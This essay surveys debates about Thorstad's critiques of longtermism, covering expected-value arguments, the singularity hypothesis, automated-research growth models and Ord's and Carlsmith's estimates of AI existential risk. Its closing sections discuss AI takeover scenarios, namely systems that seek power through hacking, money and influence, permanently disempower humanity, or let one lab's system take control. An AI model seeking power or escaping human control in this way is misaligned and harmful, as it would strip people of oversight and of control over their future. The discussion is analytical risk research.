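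In a comment on Rendall's *Extinction risk and longtermism*, Richard Yetter Chappell called Tarsney's paper "so much better" than Thorstad's work because it accounts for this kind of uncertainty.

### Chappell and the best model fallacy

Chappell's *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out* (2025) turned this complaint into a general principle. Suppose someone is 99% confident in a model on which preventing extinction is worth very little, and gives a 1% chance to a model on which it is worth 10²⁰ lives. The second model alone contributes 10¹⁸ expected lives, so it hardly matters how convincing the first one is, and a critic has to show that the second is vanishingly unlikely.

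Chappell quotes Thorstad's 2022 statement that the time of perils hypothesis is "probably false". Thorstad concluded from this that pessimism may count against the overwhelming importance of reducing existential risk. Chappell later called this reasoning the best model fallacy, the error of computing expected value from the most likely model alone and ignoring less likely ones with high stakes. In a footnote to *How to neglect the long term*, the philosopher Wilkinson cites Thorstad's doubts about a very large expected population and calls a 2023 piece by Chappell a persuasive counter-argument.

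The commenter tobycrisford objected that tiny probabilities are unavoidable. Someone who gives humanity a 10% chance of a vast future must also think that extinction in some distant century is extremely unlikely, which can sound just as overconfident. Two days later, tobycrisford withdrew the objection because if the risk in the Nth century is 1/N, which is not implausibly low, the expected length of the future is infinite.

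That retraction conceded too much. The expected length grows so slowly that it reaches only about 17 centuries over the ten million centuries in Bostrom's example. The future can have astronomical value only if the risk is lower than assumed here or later centuries are worth far more than this one.

In December, a commenter called TFD pointed out that one large positive term does not determine the overall expected value, because other possible outcomes may be bad. Chappell replied that a 1% chance of enormous value is a high stake in itself, though other high stakes could cancel it. His principle therefore shows that one way of arguing for a low expected value is bad, but not that the expected value is high.

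### The nontrivial probability gambit

Thorstad answered both critics on Reflective Altruism on 26 December 2025. He accused them of a "nontrivial probability gambit", his name for defending a doubtful claim by giving it a small but decisive probability without offering new evidence.

He first compared the gambit to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of infinite reward is reason enough to believe in God. A sceptic can reply by naming another god who punishes believers. In the same way, Thorstad wrote, anyone can name a "time of carols" in which everyone is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols for ever. He would give that a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Naming rival scenarios doesn't settle the question, so people have to argue about which are more plausible.

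Thorstad also argued that strong claims about the distant future should start with very low probabilities, because so many incompatible claims are possible that most must be very unlikely. The versions of the time of perils hypothesis that yield the highest values combine several such claims, about how soon risk will fall, how far, and for how long. He did not find it obvious that this combination deserves a probability near 1%, or even 10⁻¹⁵.

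The argument shows that a probability of 1% needs support, but not what the right number is. The claims are also closely connected. For example, settlements around many stars might both lower the risk and keep it low, so multiplying separate probabilities for the two would understate the chance of both.

Chappell complained in the comments that Thorstad had misrepresented him. He said that his 1% was only an illustration for readers with similar views, and that his post was about how expected value works. His complaint is mostly fair, since the post explicitly leaves room for people to dispute the probabilities. But Chappell had also written that the time of perils hypothesis "should" shape judgements of expected value, which assumes that its probability is not negligible.

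Chappell then objected to how Thorstad had assigned the burden of proof, since people disagree about which claims are implausible before anyone has argued for them. He found Shulman's reasons for expecting stability fairly plausible, and thought Thorstad's own assumptions about what can be neglected were extreme. He wrote that insisting others share one's starting probabilities unless they argue at length for different ones is "just stacking the deck". David T, the commenter who had earlier disputed Trammell's asteroid figures, thought the two were talking past each other. He noted that Chappell had dismissed the time of carols without giving it a probability or an argument, much as Thorstad dismissed the time of perils.

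David Mathers was "far from sure" that Thorstad was wrong to give the hypothesis an extremely low probability, but thought the carols were a poor analogy. He said there are many more ways for risk to be briefly high and then very low than for everybody to end up tied up and listening to carols. Longtermists have also argued that risk is high now, while nobody argues for the carols scenario, which everyone immediately finds silly. Most importantly, people want humanity to survive and will probably keep trying to ensure that it does.

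This last reason is the kind of direct argument that Thorstad had asked for. His 2023 paper contains a partial answer, which is that each generation bears only a small share of the harm from extinction and cannot punish later generations for being careless. Wanting humanity to survive may therefore not be enough to keep the risk low for a million years.

Thorstad explained on 29 December why his papers state no probabilities. He wrote that academic readers already know that uncertainty matters, and that referees would make him remove any figure his arguments did not support. He calls the case for the time of perils "inconclusive" so that readers can decide how weak it is. He said that most of these readers have even less confidence than he does in the views he criticises, and that journals usually reject his papers because editors or referees think those views are too poor to deserve a reply.

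Mathers answered that Chappell wanted the paper to say that the hypothesis undermines longtermism only if it is extremely improbable, not merely improbable, and had not asked for Thorstad's personal probability. Mathers reread the paper and agreed that it does not clearly say this, though he doubted that Thorstad had misunderstood the point. Thorstad had told forum readers in 2022 that a one-in-a-million chance would often be enough, so Chappell's criticism applies more to the paper than to Thorstad's understanding.

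### Shedding zeroes

Thorstad's other answer to the gambit is that longtermists cannot keep using it. He calls his strategy of combining modest objections "shedding zeroes", because each objection removes some orders of magnitude from the value claimed for longtermist work. In *#18 David Thorstad*, an episode of the podcast Bio(un)ethical, he told Pierson and Gibert that at almost every talk someone says they could accept his point and still be a longtermist. A longtermist might give up eight orders of magnitude over demographics and another nine over the time of perils. Thorstad asks whether longtermists can accept all these reductions together and still hold their view.

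As an illustration only, a 1% chance of 10³⁰ future lives gives 10²⁸ expected lives. Dividing by 10⁸ for demographics and by 10⁹ for the time of perils leaves 10¹¹. Reducing extinction risk by one in a billion would then save 100 lives in expectation. Saving 100 lives with bednets would cost about $500,000, at $5,000 per life. Greaves and MacAskill suggest that $1 billion of well-targeted spending has at least a 1-in-100,000 chance of preventing an AI catastrophe. At that rate, a one-in-a-billion reduction costs $100,000, so AI safety would still save lives at a fifth of the cost of bednets. If the number of expected lives were another ten times smaller, bednets would be cheaper.

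The outcome depends mainly on the starting figure and the size of the discounts. Starting from 10⁴⁸ lives, the same reduction in risk saves 10²² lives even after both discounts. Thorstad offered 10⁸ and 10⁹ as examples of what an objector might concede, without defending them as estimates. Bentham's Bulldog concedes only a factor of 100 each time. Multiplying the discounts assumes the two doubts are independent. A civilisation that settled the galaxy would probably be both larger and safer, so the chance of both is higher than the product of the separate chances. The initial 1% may also already include some of the doubt about population.

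Fanaticism, the view that a tiny probability of a large enough value can outweigh any certain but modest good, also matters here. The philosopher Bradley Monton proposes ignoring probabilities below 5 × 10⁻¹⁶. Greaves and MacAskill argue that longtermist work's chance of success is well above such thresholds. Thorstad replies on Reflective Altruism that the chance can easily fall below them once people account for doubts about the time of perils and the right moral theory. In his example, these two doubts together give a probability of 10⁻¹⁷, which Monton would ignore however many lives were at stake.

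Mathers has some sympathy with Thorstad's broader conclusion that if people keep finding ways in which estimates of the value of reducing existential risk could be wildly wrong, at some point they should stop trusting the estimates. But Mathers is much less confident than Thorstad that very low future risk is an extreme assumption. He suggests that about sixty expanding space colonies might bring the risk below 1 in 100,000 per century.

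### What Thorstad changed

Thorstad told Pierson and Gibert that he had to rewrite part of the demographic section of his paper because people kept asking whether he was uncertain about the projections. In the 2023 version, he repeatedly reminds readers that the projections may be wrong and asks them to apply their own views.

Thorstad strengthened the claim in his introduction after a referee thought it too weak. He had originally written that, under many assumptions, the value of reducing existential risk is "far from astronomical" once the mistakes are corrected. He changed this to say that short-term interventions are then more valuable than longtermist ones, even in models proposed by leading effective altruists. The referee was more sceptical of longtermism than Thorstad's published critics, and the change does not address Chappell's point about unlikely models. In December 2025, Thorstad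 still described his planned book, *Beyond Longtermism*, as a manuscript.

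## Replies on AI: the singularity hypothesis and the estimates of Ord and Carlsmith

Many of the replies so far rely on the claim that AI is the main danger of this century or that it will eventually make the world safe. Thorstad told Into AI Safety that anyone who credits AI with such powers has to explain where those powers come from, and that the usual explanation is the singularity hypothesis.

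### Thorstad's objections to accelerating growth

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that AI may come close to human intelligence. He disputes the growth rate that the singularity hypothesis requires. Exponential growth is often too slow. If intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold increase would take twenty years. Most defenders therefore assume hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate itself keeps rising and intelligence becomes infinite at a finite date. In one of Nick Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

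Thorstad gives five reasons for doubt. One is that such an extraordinary claim needs unusually strong evidence. Another is that good ideas become harder to find as a field matures. Chip makers doubled hardware capacity every two years from 1971 to 2014, in line with Moore's law, but they needed far more labour and money to do it because the productivity of their research fell eighteenfold. Thorstad also argues that bottlenecks can hold up a whole process. If engineers can speed up nine tenths of a process without limit but can't speed up the remaining tenth, the whole process runs at most ten times faster. He adds that physical limits are close, since the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom.

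His last reason is that intelligence seems to grow more slowly than the computing resources used to produce it. Exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, and in measures of protein folding and weather prediction. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

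Thorstad then turns to the two best-known philosophical defences of the singularity hypothesis. David Chalmers, in a 2010 paper, proposed that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. His evidence was that the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person was fairly small, yet Turing was able to design a computer and the average person could design nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the earliest days of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries. He also argues that it conflates intelligence with design ability, since plenty of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than he was and could not have designed a computer.

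Bostrom models the rate of improvement in AI as the effort applied divided by "recalcitrance", the effort needed for each unit of improvement, and gives several reasons to expect recalcitrance to stay low. Thorstad finds some of these reasons plausible but too weak. He accepts that faster hardware and bigger training sets will improve AI, for example, but sees nothing to suggest that they will produce superintelligence. He thinks other reasons, such as the idea that a single software insight might be enough, merely restate the singularity hypothesis. Bostrom also reads Moore's law as a doubling of capability with roughly constant effort, and Thorstad answers that the effort rose enormously.

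Thorstad's wording became milder between the working paper *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022) and the journal version (2024). He called the growth assumptions "implausible" in the first abstract and "undersupported" in the second. He recommended "very low credence" in the hypothesis in 2022 and "low credence" in 2024. He still thinks it should be uncontroversial that the hypothesis is false, but now adds "though others may disagree". Both versions give the same five reasons.

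### The weak and strong hypotheses

In July 2025, Kirk-Giannini, a philosopher at Rutgers University, announced the main rebuttal, *Rebooting the Singularity*, written with Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought (Kirk-Giannini 2025). They argue that philosophers have underrated the hypothesis, and they distinguish two versions of it. The weak version predicts a period of rapid progress once AI systems can contribute to AI research. The strong version also predicts the sustained, accelerating growth that Thorstad disputes. They think the weak version is nearly as worrying for safety, has much better arguments behind it and is much less exposed to the objections.

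Toby Ord does not mention Thorstad, but his paper *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gives the clearest account of why modest growth could still be dangerous. He imagines that AI makes AI research ten times faster without changing the shape of the growth curve. Each year would then bring a decade's worth of progress. Safety research and public deliberation might not keep up, and society would have less chance to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful systems before much stronger ones arrived.

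In Thorstad's own example of a bottleneck, one tenth of the work cannot be sped up, but the whole process could still run up to ten times faster. His argument from bottlenecks therefore counts heavily against the strong hypothesis but hardly at all against the weak one.

Thorstad was impatient with the distinction when he spoke to Into AI Safety in October 2025. He said that a 2012 anthology had settled the definition, which includes accelerating growth and a fundamental break in human history, and that people were now using the word "weak" to "backpedal out of what people said". He considers the weak hypothesis a different claim that needs a separate discussion. He has a good case about the history of the term. But his paper uses doubts about the singularity to cast doubt on existential risk from AI, so it matters a great deal whether a weaker claim would support the same fears.

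### When research outpaces diminishing returns

Kirk-Giannini and Davidson also defend the strong hypothesis, with a mathematical model of when growth accelerates. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, use a closely related model. Let S be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much work it gets out of a given stock of chips, and let L be the amount of research labour. Software then improves at a rate proportional to

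L^λ · S^(1−β)

The exponent λ is at most 1, and lower if researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's efforts. The faster ideas become harder to find, the higher the exponent β. L does not depend on S when humans do the research, but when AI does it, better software lets more AI workers run on the same chips. L then grows in proportion to S, and the rate becomes proportional to S^(1+λ−β). Growth accelerates if λ is greater than β, that is, if r = λ/β is above 1. This ratio is the number of times software efficiency eventually doubles each time research effort doubles.

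The model therefore includes Thorstad's premise that ideas become harder to find, but this prevents acceleration only if it happens fast enough. His main example suggests that in hardware it did not. Research effort rose eighteenfold, which is just over four doublings. If chip capacity doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, it doubled more than twenty times, or about five times for each doubling of effort. Davidson and colleagues take their estimate for hardware from the economic study that Thorstad cites, and they also arrive at r = 5. If the chips had been doing the research, progress would have accelerated. It might not accelerate now, however, because physical limits on transistor size may end the trend, as Davidson and colleagues acknowledge.

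Software is much closer to the threshold. They estimate that r is between 0.83 and 1.3, using studies of chess engines and computer vision because nobody has a reliable estimate for research at leading AI companies. If λ is 1, each doubling of efficiency takes about 15% less time than the one before when r is 1.3, and about 15% more when r is 0.83. If the first doubling takes two months, a thousandfold improvement takes about eleven months in the first case and about three and a half years in the second. Only the first case fits the strong hypothesis, but progress in the second would still be very fast.

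### Copies of a researcher and the disputed figures

A commenter on the EA Forum objected to the assumption that the number of AI researchers rises in proportion to available computing power, adjusted for better software. The commenter argued that human researchers bring different ideas and training, while copies of an AI are identical, and that doubling the computing power behind a chatbot does not make its answers twice as good.

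Kirk-Giannini answered that the copies would work on many tasks in parallel rather than trying to improve one answer. He imagined a machine that could duplicate Ava, a talented researcher at a leading laboratory. The copies would start with the same knowledge, but they could retrain and have new ideas, whereas a company that keeps hiring has to settle for less and less able people. The commenter agreed that a few copies of Ava would be nearly as good as new colleagues, but expected a company staffed entirely by Avas to be "a literal groupthink factory".

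How much this disagreement matters depends on r. If research labour grows as computing power raised to an exponent γ, growth accelerates only if γ times r is above 1. Kirk-Giannini is confident that γ is about 1. If r is 1.3, γ could fall to about 0.77 before growth stopped accelerating.

The same commenter then questioned the paper's figures for r, which came from a 2024 survey by Ege Erdil and colleagues. The paper gave 1.51 for linear programming, a standard type of optimisation problem, but the commenter read the survey's central estimate as 1.077. The paper also gave the lower end of the range as 0.082 instead of 0.82. Kirk-Giannini acknowledged the decimal error and a second mistake. He had meant to use the survey's simpler calculation, which gives 1.66, because he was suspicious of its more complex model.

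The choice of method matters a lot. At r = 1.66, growth would accelerate with γ as low as 0.6, so the copies could be much less useful than new colleagues. At r = 1.077, γ must be at least 0.93, and the commenter's doubts about groupthink could be decisive. The corrected range for r also extends below 1, where growth would not accelerate even if copies were perfect substitutes.

### Bottlenecks and physical limits

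Davidson and colleagues include feedback from software and also from better chips, research in general and economic output, which pays for more chips. Because hardware has high returns, the combined feedback is much stronger than any single loop. In their model, growth becomes hyperbolic if AI can do 13% of the tasks in every part of the economy. If only software research were automated, AI would have to do about 100% of the tasks in it.

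The low threshold depends on an assumption that Thorstad would reject. In the January version, rapid progress on some tasks can always make up for slow progress on others, so bottlenecks cannot stop growth. That version openly sets this problem aside. A later version, *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, addresses it and concludes that bottlenecks do not overturn the result if automation spreads to new tasks quickly enough. In one simulation, complete automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere lead to a singularity within six years. This directly challenges Thorstad's claim that a single bottleneck is enough to stop growth, but the result now depends on how fast AI will take over the remaining tasks, which is uncertain.

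Forethought's earlier *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* estimates the chance that each loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself at about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. These estimates are qualitative judgements, and the chip production loop also requires people to build factories.

Ord is more sceptical than Davidson about a true singularity. He points out that AI improves in steps, each of which takes time, and proves that capability can reach infinity in finite time only if the time per step shrinks towards zero fast enough. Adjusting the software around a model may take seconds, but better pretraining takes months and a new way of printing chips could take decades. He finds it plausible that growth will accelerate as AI takes over the research, settle into a faster exponential and eventually level off. *What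 remains of the singularity hypothesis?* similarly calls the most extreme takeoffs "highly improbable" but treats a fast and dangerous change in capabilities as credible.

Thorstad also expects growth to flatten, and compares AI to the world's population, which once seemed on course to become infinite in 2026. Ord replies to this kind of argument that a growth model needs to fit only for a while. If AI levels off many orders of magnitude above where it started, a hyperbolic curve could describe most of the rise.

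### How to measure intelligence

Ord's paper also undermines part of Thorstad's argument that intelligence lags behind computing power. Chess ratings measure strength on a logarithmic scale, with every 400 points multiplying the odds of beating a given opponent by ten. A program that gains 400 points each decade therefore improves linearly in rating but exponentially in its odds of winning. Thorstad had invited his opponents to name a measure of performance that grows exponentially, and the odds of winning are such a measure.

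But neither scale is obviously the right measure of intelligence, and Thorstad also asks what a thousandfold increase in intelligence would mean and why it would bring enormous power. The growth models largely leave this question out, because they measure how much research AI can do. Ord notes that such a model describes an explosion of labour, and that someone still has to model an explosion of intelligence. A company with a million tireless programmers might make rapid progress without ever building anything as far beyond humans as humans are beyond mice, the comparison Chalmers used.

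### Evidence from 2026

When Thorstad's paper appeared in 2024, discussion of AI's contribution to AI research was mostly theoretical. By 2026 there was some direct evidence. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, says in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) that recent models seem to speed up software developers substantially, whereas models from early 2025 had slowed experienced developers down. METR's *Expenditure horizon* (2026) cites researchers' own reports of twofold and fourfold productivity gains, but urges great caution about both.

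These findings support the first step of the weak hypothesis, that AI can contribute substantially to improving AI. They do not settle how fast returns diminish. A programmer who works four times faster may still have to wait for the same experiments to finish. METR also notes that agents could do well on textbook problems in AI research without being able to improve the highly optimised methods that leading companies use.

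AI progress also seems to have sped up. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared several possible trends on four measures of capability and found strong evidence of acceleration on three.

Thorstad had written that current growth trends in AI were likely to slow, which looks wrong, at least for now. But his main claim is about growth sustained over many orders of magnitude, and he always allowed that progress might accelerate for a time. Epoch AI attributes the acceleration it found to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A new method of that kind could produce a single burst of progress rather than the continuing gains a feedback loop would produce.

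Thorstad was reluctant to make predictions of his own. In October 2025 he told Into AI Safety that enthusiasts and sceptics had both made ungrounded forecasts, and that sceptics had embarrassed themselves by naming things AI would never do that it then did within months. He knew of models that conflicted with his view, including work by Epoch AI and people at Open Philanthropy, but said that critics usually responded in other ways.

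### The estimates of Ord and Carlsmith

Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at 1 in 6, and most of that comes from his 10% estimate for AI. In an interview with Into AI Safety, Thorstad named AI as the risk people exaggerate most, followed by pandemics. In his paper, he tries to weaken the best-known argument for such estimates, which comes from Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, but he doesn't offer an estimate of his own.

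In that argument, AI becomes superintelligent so quickly that one system gains control of the world. Two further premises support the claim that its goals would be dangerous: high intelligence is compatible with almost any goal, and agents with very different goals will tend to seek power and resources. Thorstad's doubts about the singularity concern the first step. In separate work, he criticises the mathematical theorems meant to show that AI systems will seek power.

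Joe Carlsmith's 2021 report does not need a singularity. It multiplies the probabilities of six claims about the period up to 2070, each assuming the ones before it:

| Claim | Carlsmith's probability |
|---|---|
| People can build capable AI systems that plan and act strategically | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than attractive but unsafe ones | 40% |
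| Some systems seek power in ways that do great damage | 65% |
| This ends with humanity permanently disempowered | 40% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Carlsmith's probabilities multiply to about 5%, and he later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Thorstad commends him for trying to make the case without a singularity but thinks he says too little about the fifth claim. Carlsmith replaces the godlike powers Bostrom attributes to AI with more ordinary ones, such as hacking, money, social influence and access to weapons. Thorstad wants a detailed account of how these could destroy humanity or permanently limit its future. Citing Ord, he notes that even using every nuclear weapon to kill as many people as possible would probably not cause an existential catastrophe.

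The comparison with nuclear war works better against claims of extinction than against claims of disempowerment. Survivors can rebuild after a nuclear war ends, but an AI system that had seized power could keep defending its position, and Carlsmith's claim is about permanent loss of control. Still, Thorstad can reasonably ask for the missing steps, and the estimate is sensitive to them. If the fifth probability were 4% instead of 40%, the product would fall to about 0.5%. That would reduce the value of AI safety work to a tenth, but the risk would still be about fifty times Ord's figure for all natural risks in a century.

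Thorstad raises two other difficulties for arguments that do not assume a singularity. If AI improves slowly, rival projects have time to catch up and people have time to react, so a single system is less likely to take over. With Ord's tenfold speed-up, though, a company three months ahead of its nearest rival would have a lead worth two and a half years of progress at the old pace. This makes a takeover by one system easier to imagine without a singularity, although a technical lead does not by itself give anyone control of the world.

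Thorstad also questions the urgency of AI safety work. He suggests that if dangerous AI is far off, safety research on today's systems may be useless for whatever replaces them, and later generations will be richer and better informed. This objection was stronger when he wrote the paper, which cites surveys in which the median AI researcher gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving by about 2050. AI progress has accelerated since then, so it is less safe to assume a long wait, even if one accepts all his arguments about the singularity.
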